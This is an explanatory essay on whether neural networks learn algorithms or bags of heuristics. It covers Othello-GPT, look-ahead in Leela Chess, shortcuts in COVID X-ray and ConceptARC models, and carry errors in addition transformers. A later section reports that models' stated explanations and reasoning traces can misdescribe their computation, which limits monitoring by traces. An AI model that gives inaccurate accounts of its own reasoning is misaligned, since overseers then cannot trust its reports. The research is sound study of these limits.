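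More than half of the neurons in the layer did not fit short rules, and Singh and colleagues think these neurons probably take part in more distributed computations. They also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar that, by their account, found "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move. If that is right, the local rules are only part of how the network updates its board.

The network also reuses its computations more than the word "bag" suggests. Its earlier layers mostly build a representation of the board, which layers 5 and 6 use to find legal moves. When Singh and colleagues erased the directions that encode the board after layer 5, newly trained classifiers could recover the board no better than chance, so the network's move rules all seem to share one copy of it.

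The board representation also has some internal structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes it with one vector for each of the 64 squares, one for each of the three possible states of a square, and a shared way of combining them. This description was as accurate as separate classifiers and took 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. But it is evidence about how the network represents the board, and a loose collection of heuristics could still have computed that representation.

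Othello-GPT looks least like an algorithm in how it would scale to larger boards. On an 8×8 board, 1,036 different lines of discs can make a move legal, and the network has neurons that respond to particular lines in particular places. A programmer would instead write one rule that starts from the empty square and goes over the opponent's discs in each of the eight directions until it reaches a disc of your own. That rule would be the same length for a 10×10 board, which has 2,256 such lines, but a network that dealt with each place separately would need many more neurons.

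Coverage is very good but incomplete. The move that Othello-GPT rates highest is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. A short program that applied the rules would give illegal moves zero probability.

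The training data matters too. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a version trained on real championship games. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games. The standard version is trained on random games, which probably help because they contain many positions that no good player would reach.

These failures may be due more to the network's design than to a failure to find the algorithm. The obvious procedure updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the board it computed after move 20 when it processes move 21, because that board exists only in later layers, which the early layers can't access. Some readers of the 2024 report therefore argued, plausibly but without proof, that many local rules running in parallel may be close to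 the best solution this architecture allows.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal play, a separate search program uses the network to explore possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without this search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network receives a single position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. They wanted to know whether it considers future moves during that pass or only recognizes moves that tend to be good.

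They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller, weaker version does not, so that simple pattern recognition was less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

Leela has separate activations for each square of the board, so the team could patch the squares one at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in this puzzle) greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. The average effect was enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching most other squares had much less effect. One attention head often carried information from the square of that later move to the square of the first move. A simple classifier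 could predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that future moves influence the choice of the present one, but Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithm. They selected difficult positions that the network got right, so their results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also didn't test whether it compares several lines of play.

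Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that last problem. He found signs that the network considers alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out also mattered for these more distant moves, so the network reuses at least some of its machinery. But the effects varied a lot with the type of position. Some heads, for example, mattered much more when the opponent would capture the piece that had just moved. The signal for the seventh move was weak, and Cruz thinks it is near the network's limit. A search program can look further ahead if it has more time, whereas one pass through a network always has the same number of layers.

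The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. In these puzzles they found the same three signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found in puzzles the network solved.

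Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Yet in 97% of cases, its other output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they adjusted the activations to counteract that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

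Leela contains something that resembles a look-ahead algorithm, but that algorithm doesn't account for all of the network's play. Learned preferences compete with the result of the look-ahead and sometimes override it. Someone who studied a sample of solved puzzles and found only the look-ahead could easily overestimate how much of the play it explains.

### From memorized sums to a general circuit

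The best-known example of a network moving from memorization to an algorithm involves a much simpler task. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a cycle of 113, like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The training data contained about 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers.

The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. By then it was using only a handful of the dials from the Clock account.

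The network changed more gradually than its score. Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit had formed well before the jump, while the memorized answers were still causing errors on new pairs. Training's penalty on large weights eventually removed the memorized answers, since the general circuit could do the same job with smaller weights. For a long stretch of training, then, the network contained both memorized answers and an algorithm, so neither label alone described it.

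The finished network passes the coverage test, including on the roughly 70% of pairs left out of its training, and it uses the same dials for every pair. But it can only add on a cycle of 113 and would have to be retrained for a cycle of 114.

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. While the Clock adds two angles, the Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers on a dial and gets the answer from where the midpoint falls. This fails when the numbers lie opposite each other, as 3 and 8 do on a dial of ten, because the midpoint is then the centre of the dial whatever the sum. The network gets round this by using several dials, since numbers opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another.

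Each dial in the Pizza is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it works on some pairs and not on others. Together they solve the task. People usually describe the Pizza as an algorithm, even though it has the same basic arrangement as the 23 rules: partial sources of information that make up for each other's gaps. (Whether a method that no person would use counts as competence is a separate problem.)

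In both 2023 studies, researchers trained a network and then worked out what it had learned. Some later work instead proves in advance what a network will learn. *MINAR* (2026) cites a 2025 proof about graph networks, which pass information between connected points. The proof shows that a suitably designed graph network learns Bellman-Ford, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, if its training favours solutions that use few weights. This kind of guarantee is stronger than anything researchers have established by inspecting a trained network, but it covers only a narrow class of networks, far from general language models.

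### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, June 2026) formally defines "heuristic" and shows how hard the definition is to apply. The study asked seven openly available language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models did well when one quantity was far larger than the other, and much worse when the two were close.

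If the quantities have numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ and units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first is larger exactly when this sum is positive:

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The team then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models, the exact sum explained 69% of the variation in its preferences on metric lengths, but only 2% when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two much cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% overall and 76% in the close cases. These cues treat 110 cm versus 1.2 m the same as 900 cm versus 1.2 m, since in both cases the first quantity has the larger number and the smaller unit. A model that relied on them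 would make systematic mistakes, and the team observed such mistakes.

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule, based on simple cues, that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. By this definition, comparing only the numbers is a heuristic, and so is comparing only the units. But the two brackets in the formula are these same two comparisons, and a model that adds them with equal weight gets the correct rule, which is not a heuristic. The models' method is inexact because they seem to rely on coarse versions of the two comparisons, or to combine them badly.

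This also affects how to read the study's causal experiment. The team replaced the parts of the activations that encode the difference in numbers and the difference in units with values from other questions, then checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same experiment did for alternative explanations, such as the model converting both quantities to a common scale. But the team predicted each answer by adding the two differences and checking whether the result was positive. That rule is correct, so a model that used it perfectly would also pass. The experiment supports the division into numbers and units, but the evidence for crude heuristics comes from the pattern of preferences and mistakes.

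The paper states that neither its methods nor its findings "uniquely identify" the mechanism that the models use. Its description of the models as a bag of heuristics is a simpler, high-level account of their behaviour, and more than one mechanism could fit it. The main experiments tested short answers without written working. A version of Qwen3 that reasons in text often converted the units explicitly, though on easy questions it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

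### Are heuristics all there is?

Some people suggest that everything a neural network does is a bag of heuristics. On this view, each layer applies many simple functions to the results of earlier layers, and what looks like complex reasoning is a long chain of these steps. This fits quite a lot of the evidence. It would explain why switching off part of a network often does little damage, since other heuristics may push towards the same output. It also gives researchers something definite to look for.

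However, "simple function" also describes the parts of almost any computer. A standard circuit for adding two numbers consists of logic gates that each combine a few bits, none of which adds the numbers by itself. A normal program that checks for legal moves in Othello also runs on the processor as a long series of small local checks. If these count as heuristics, the term no longer distinguishes a chip that always adds correctly from a network that often guesses. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would count against the view. Its defenders have conceded that one can break down basically anything into heuristics with a large enough bag.

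Researchers who claim that a network is a collection of heuristics could make the claim testable by adding limits that a network might fail to meet. For example, they might say that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in earlier layers, or that a person can understand it without knowing much about the others in its own layer. But there is no agreed list of limits, which is part of a wider problem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in this field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

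Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise find no precise notion of a valid interpretation. To get around this, they propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without writing it down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. In principle, researchers could then compare a trained network with one whose algorithm they already know, and choose a label later.

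Theoretical computer science suggests a sharper version of the growth test. A circuit can take only one size of input, so handling inputs of every size requires a family of circuits. In an arbitrary family, each circuit could be completely different from the last. The family amounts to an algorithm if a single short program can generate all its circuits.

By this standard, having a thousand local rules doesn't disqualify Othello-GPT. One short rule, about going over the opponent's discs in eight directions, describes all 1,036 lines that make moves legal. If the network's neurons followed that rule, they would be a parallel version of the algorithm, with one copy of the rule for each place on the board. The neuron that responds to A4 regardless of whose discs are next to it suggests that they follow the rule only roughly. Othello-GPT is also a single circuit for a single board, so studying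 it can't settle whether the same kind of training would produce matching rules on a larger board.

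## When do correct answers rest on spurious features, surface rules or memorized patterns?

Language models use crude heuristics for arithmetic, but these mostly depend on the numbers in the problem. Other models have reached right answers using information irrelevant to the question, and the best-documented case comes from medicine.

### Chest X-rays and the letter in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy, because several groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their negative images from another. A network that could tell the two sources apart would score perfectly without using any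 information from the lungs.

The groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the models. So the team built its own versions, hundreds of them, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. It trained some on a dataset like those in the earlier studies, with 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. It trained others on a dataset that looked safer because all the images came from the Valencia region of Spain. Then it tested each model on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset.

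DeGrave and colleagues measured the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen COVID-19 image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Average AUCs were above 0.99 on images from the models' own datasets, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from elsewhere. The models therefore lost about half of their lead over guessing, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26 in one case and 0.20 in the other. A university article (Allen School, 2021) says, less exactly, that accuracy fell by half. Using the Spanish dataset did not prevent the drop, perhaps because its positive and negative images still came from separate collections made at different times.

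To find out what the models were using, the team first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the models may have picked up some real signs of disease. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters varies between hospitals.

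Next, the team trained another network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. The new network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed letters and altered the borders. The original models usually misclassified the redrawn images.

That still doesn't show which of the changes mattered, so the team edited images by hand. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability that the negative image was positive rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive image barely changed, falling from almost 100% to about 99%, so the model must have relied on other features of that image. This test used a single pair of images, so it doesn't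 show how often a letter has this large an effect.

The drop at other hospitals remained when the team used simpler networks, and when it counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second check tested whether less visible disease in the Spanish images could explain the drop. Their labels came from laboratory tests, and a person can test positive with clear lungs, while images in journals probably show obvious disease.

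Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Networks can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at hospitals they were not trained on. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that relies on sex will do better than chance at both. The patient's position in the image also carried over as a shortcut to some extent. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. That follows if shortcuts accounted for the half lost at the new hospital and at least some of the remaining half, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

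DeGrave gave the Allen School a similar example, in which a model infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises its estimate of the disease risk because the disease is more common in older people. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se". It could still mislead a doctor, who already knows the patient's age and would count it twice by treating the X-ray result as separate evidence.

DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", so the study is better evidence of a flaw in the research than of harm to patients. Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the correct answer in one popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had assembled. But more data of the same kind may not help, as *A Pipeline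 for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out, and the problem is not limited to COVID-19.

### Right grid, unintended rule

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for shortcuts in a test of abstract reasoning called ConceptARC (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Its 480 puzzles are about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

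The team gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, either as images or as text with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They asked for both the finished grid and the rule, then sorted the rules by hand. A rule counted as intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

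In one puzzle, the solver sees a line of colours, each represented by a digit, and has to output the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer. But the digits are arbitrary labels, so their order is a spurious feature. Numbering the colours differently could change the rule's answer to the same puzzle.

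The table shows which rules accompanied the correct answers. The models could run Python code in these tests.

| Solver | Form of puzzle | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
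| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

On text puzzles, about a fifth of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended rule. The paper often cites 27% for o3, but that figure also includes incorrect rules. On image puzzles, Gemini gave an unintended rule for one of its 28 correct answers and Claude for two of its 33, but these are too few correct answers to show much about how often either model gives unintended rules.

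People look much better, at 3.2%, but the researchers could not classify almost 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. In the unlikely case that all of these were unintended or incorrect, the combined human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. Leaving the unclassified rules out gives about 9%. People also saw only images, so they had no digits to be misled by. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts on the text version. Their main point, that a high score on the text version doesn't show that a model reasons with humanlike concepts, doesn't depend on the human figures.

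The study also includes no rules from people who got a puzzle wrong. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 similar puzzles to 260 people and found that their wrong answers were often very alike, so people probably settle on unintended rules too, at least when they fail.

The published percentages imply that, on text puzzles, o3 stated an intended rule 275 times and got 264 of those grids right (96%). It stated an unintended rule 137 times and got only 76 right (55%). Gemini's success rates are almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty, since unintended rules were most common for a few concepts that the models found hard, such as which shape is at the bottom of a stack. Even so, a rule that fits two or three examples for the wrong reason will often fail on the next one, and a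 grader who sees only the correct grids will miss this weakness.

The models also sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged a grid's size or misread its colours, then applied a good rule to an inaccurate version of the grid. On text puzzles, o3 gave the intended rule with only 11 of its 117 wrong answers. Claude did so with 64 of 216, though graders had rejected some of Claude's answers only because of their format.

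The label "unintended" covers different kinds of rules. Sorting colours by their code numbers is a clear mistake about what matters. But in a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule checked whether the empty area next to a cell was connected to the edge of the grid. Programmers often use a similar test to decide what lies outside a shape, so this may not be a shortcut. Classifying the rules also takes some judgment, and pairs of researchers who sorted the same rules agreed 85% of the time. When a model attempted the same text puzzle three times, its rules all got the same label in only slightly more than half of cases.

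Newer models do far better on related puzzles. An early version of o3, at its most expensive setting, scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a harder relative of ConceptARC. "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5%. Beger and colleagues have not classified the rules of any model newer than the three in their study, so they can't say whether the rules have improved too.

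The scores limit how common the problem could be. If unintended rules still failed 45% of the time, as o3's did, a model that gets only 2.5% of puzzles wrong could be using them on at most about 6% of puzzles. But a stronger model might find unintended rules that fail less often, or might have seen many similar puzzles during training.

### Changing the surface of a familiar problem

Some memorized patterns link familiar wording, rather than an exact question, to its usual answer. In a well-known riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time. If someone changes the riddle so that the boat has room for everything, the correct answer is one trip, but a system that relies on recognizing the riddle might still give the usual seven crossings.

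Researchers can test whether a model relies on shortcuts by changing details that should make no difference to someone who knows how to solve the problem. In 2024 a team at Apple did this systematically with GSM-Symbolic, which turned school word problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. The models of the time tended to do worse when the numbers changed. Similarly, according to Beger and colleagues, GPT-3 had matched people on puzzles about strings of letters, but later studies found that it and GPT-4 had trouble with variations that did not affect people's performance.

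Beger and colleagues also tried a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the public versions of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2. They left the puzzles alone but replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They ran each version twice:

| Puzzle set | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
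| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the drop of about 14 points is much larger than the difference between two runs of the same version. Beger and colleagues think that training on these puzzles has made the model rely too much on the usual digits. Still, the model kept more than four fifths of its score, so it can't simply have been reproducing memorized solutions that depend on those digits.

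The lost points have at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorized some of the puzzles, which are public, in their usual form. It may use the order of the digits as a shortcut, as Claude did in the puzzle about the middle colour. Or it may find grids of punctuation marks harder to read. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. A further test could keep the ten digits but shuffle which colour each stands for. The grids would be as easy to read as before, so any remaining drop would point to memory or digit shortcuts. New puzzles in the usual digits could then help separate those two. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.2, so the drop may be smaller now.

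A model that solves a word problem about 12 apples but fails the same problem about 87 apples may have memorized the first answer, or it may have set up both problems correctly and made a multiplication error in the second. Llama3-8B, for example, gets some arithmetic problems right and others wrong even without a story, because its arithmetic heuristics are unreliable.

Passing such a test doesn't rule out memorization either. Ben, the pupil with the memorized table, would pass any test that only swapped one two-digit fraction for another. To rule out memorization, the changed problem has to be one the system couldn't have stored. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, nobody outside the company knows exactly what it might have stored.

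### Does the stated reason cause the answer?

The ConceptARC study relied on the rules that the models stated, but models can misdescribe how they reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added numbers by the schoolbook method, when its mechanism worked quite differently. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and found that it did in more than 90% of cases for every model.

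A correct rule paired with a correct grid is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation also matched its correct sum without describing how it computed it. Wrong grids are better evidence. If a model states an odd rule about the sizes and colour codes of shapes, and its grid is wrong in just the way that rule predicts, the rule probably influenced the answer. Models are also unlikely to have copied such odd rules from human explanations. The stated rules are therefore decent evidence of how these models reached their answers, though nobody has confirmed them by looking inside the models.

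The problem is harder with reasoning traces, because a trace can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains that each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next step, so the text can carry intermediate results forward. The paper distinguishes this role from what the words mean to someone reading them as English. Similarly, a person might keep count by moving coins between two piles, and would need the coins but not the pictures on them.

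Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the meaning of reasoning traces affects a model's performance. According to Quanta Magazine, the group replaced the correct traces in a model's training data with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct solution.

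*Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from results like these that traces help performance, but that users should not read them as explanations or rely on them to monitor models in safety-critical uses. The experiment supports the claim that a trace can help without being meaningful. It is weaker evidence about large commercial models, which have learned from a huge amount of human reasoning and may use the meaning of their traces even if a model trained on one formal task does not. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace, but that doesn't show what models usually do.

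*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tested which steps in a trace affect the model's answer. It calls a step "true thinking" if it has a real causal effect on the answer and "decorative" if it has very little. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in a step and had the model answer at that point. For example, they might change "so the total is 48" to "so the total is 51".

They did this under two conditions, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered. Both conditions are necessary because, as in the logic-gate example, altering one step may change nothing if another is also enough to produce the answer. When the earlier steps are altered, the researchers can see whether the remaining step is enough to restore the original answer.

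Quanta Magazine reports on a study of openly available reasoning models in which between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly hurt the models' performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, advised caution with these reasoning traces because "they may not be linked to the final output".

That range also means that 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, so the traces as a whole were not decorative. Some of the other steps may also have been useful. Checking a sum is worthwhile even when the check confirms the answer and so doesn't change it. And if a model corrects a mistaken "51" and uses 48, the step will look decorative even though the model took it into account.

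*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) measures the effect of each step in a response without altering the steps. The researchers stop the response after each step, let the model finish it many times, and record the share of completions that reach a given answer. If the share rises from 40% to 70% after one step, that step mattered. With ordinary prompts, responses typically contained at least one step that lastingly shifted this share by 10 percentage points or more.

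The paper also traced how models arrive at wrong answers. The models without special reasoning training were committed to their wrong answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning model. In that 12.4%, the reasoning model's trace led up to an answer it was going to give anyway. It moved towards its mistake gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. So when a model goes wrong, what it writes along the way usually influences its final answer.

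None of these measurements shows that the written steps describe the model's computation. A step can greatly change the answer and still misdescribe what the model is doing, and a sensible step can have no effect on the answer.

### Are these results out of date?

Apple's 2025 paper on the "illusion of thinking" reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls these results "wrong" and blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Apple did not make its researchers available to respond.

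Bubeck may well be right about accuracy. The models in the ConceptARC study are old too, and every researcher who spoke to the magazine accepted that findings about small open models may not hold for the best commercial ones. But his reply addressed only Apple's results, and the experiments on traces would need a different answer. Kambhampati claims that the models' traces need not mean what they appear to mean. He doesn't deny that the models solve hard problems, and his claim could be true even of a model that solved every problem.

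To check this in the newest models, researchers would have to read and alter the models' traces, which few people outside the companies can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that users see only a summary. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Bubeck, however, told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought itself and that anyone could read it.

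## Does knowing the mechanism reveal errors that test scores miss?

Looking inside a model takes time and often requires access that few people have. It is worth doing if it reveals mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Addition is one task where tests can easily miss mistakes.

To add 99,999 and 1, you have to carry from the last column through all the others. In any sum of two five-digit numbers, a carry runs the whole way like this if the last two digits add up to at least 10 and each of the other four pairs adds up to exactly 9. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to at least 10 and 10 add up to 9. If the digits are random (and numbers may start with zeros), the chance is

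$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045,$$

or 0.0045%.

Suppose a model gets all of these sums wrong and every other sum right. Its accuracy is 99.9955%. A test of $n$ random sums misses the fault with probability $(1 - 0.000045)^n$, which is about 64% for 10,000 sums. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.000045)} \approx 67{,}000.$$

Each extra column makes such a carry ten times rarer. With ten-digit numbers it occurs about once in 2.2 billion sums, so a tester would need almost 6.7 billion random sums to have the same chance of finding the fault.

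### A fault that analysis predicted

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer network they trained to add five-digit numbers. People start adding from the units, but this network outputs its answer from left to right. That makes carrying awkward, because the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the units column.

For each middle digit of the answer, three attention heads gather information from three columns. One supplies the sum of the digit's own column, ignoring any carry. Another detects whether the column to the right produces a carry or sums to exactly 9, and the third detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry. Later neurons combine these results into a digit. Quirke and Barez think the neurons have memorized the right digit for each of the 60 possible combinations, but they did not prove this.

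This method can handle 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The thousands digit of the second answer should be 1 because of a carry that starts in the units, but the heads only cover the hundreds and the tens. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would do badly on such sums, and experiments confirmed it.

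The mechanism also predicts roughly how often the network should fail. With random digits, 1.35% of five-digit sums contain a carry that passes through at least two 9s in a row (three possible starting columns, each with a chance of $0.45 \times 0.1^2$). *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later tested a million questions on a one-layer model that had reproduced the earlier results, and the model got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26%. If the questions were random, these long carries could account for nearly all of its mistakes, though similar totals don't prove that the same sums failed.

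Someone who knew only this model's test score would expect a wrong answer about once in 80 sums, while someone who also knew the mechanism could say which sums to avoid. That knowledge came only partly from the network's activations. Quirke and Barez had begun by listing the steps that any correct method of addition needs, and they noticed during training that the network had trouble with long carries. A tester who thought carefully about addition might have suspected the same fault without looking inside the network.

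### Checking each part of the carry

For the later study, Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small networks, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Sixteen could only add, 7 could only subtract, and 23 could do both. The team adjusted 60% of the training examples to make rare cases, such as long carries, more common.

By examining the networks that became accurate, the team worked out an exact method of adding from left to right. It gives each column one of three values:

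$$ST = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits add up to 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if they add up to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if they add up to 9} \end{cases}$$

A column with the value 0 never passes on a carry, and a column with the value 1 always does. $U$ means "uncertain", because a column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. (The last column can't receive a carry, so a 9 there counts as 0.) To determine whether a carry reaches a digit of the answer, the method checks the columns to its right, nearest first, until it finds a value other than $U$. In 555 + 448, the first two columns are uncertain and the last adds up to 13, so a carry passes through every column and the answer starts with 1.

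The team then wrote a program to search each network for the parts that carry out each step. A candidate was usually an attention head at a particular position in the text. It had to use the right digits, be at a position where the necessary information was available, and come after any steps whose results it needed. A six-digit model had to satisfy more than 30 such constraints. For the three-valued step, the candidate's outputs also had to form separate clusters for 0, 1 and $U$. Finally, the program ablated each candidate to confirm the predicted effect.

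A model counted as accurate if it got fewer than 10 questions in a million wrong for each operation it had learned. Of the 46 models, 29 met this standard, including two that could only subtract. In each of the other 27 accurate models, the search found every required step in a valid position and in an order that satisfied every constraint. These models differed in which heads performed which steps and in how many spare components they had, but they all shared this basic circuit.

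Nine of the addition models made no mistakes in a million questions, but the paper's confidence intervals show that their true error rate could still be as high as 3.69 per million. For ten-digit numbers, a million random sums have only about a 0.045% chance of including a carry that runs through every column, so a perfect score would be almost no evidence that a model can handle that case. The circuit is some evidence that it can, and the team also reports that most of its models can solve hand-picked sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448.

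Testers can easily misjudge which cases are hard. According to the paper, the class with the deepest carries makes up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions. That is far too common for sums in which a carry starts in the last column and passes through the other nine. It matches the chance that the digits in each of the ten columns add up to at least 10, since $0.45^{10} \approx 0.00034$. Each column in such a sum produces its own carry, so the network doesn't need to pass one along. A tester who used these sums as the hardest cases could completely miss the fault in the one-layer network.

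Quirke and colleagues did deeper causal tests on four of the models. When they patched in activations that changed only the carry that decides a digit, exactly that digit of the answer changed. In a separate test on a five-digit model, they kept only the parts on their map, 48 of 152, and set the rest to their average activations. The model retained 94% of its normal accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random parts instead.

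The map was much less complete for subtraction. In a six-digit model that could both add and subtract, the mapped parts kept only about half of the normal accuracy when the answer was positive and 37% when it was negative. The search had overlooked attention heads that deliver the borrowed digit. Ablating any one of them made little difference because the others did the same job, as in the logic-gate example. Restoring about ten of these heads brought subtraction back to at least 94%. The model had still passed the search, so finding every expected step does not mean that researchers have found everything the model depends on.

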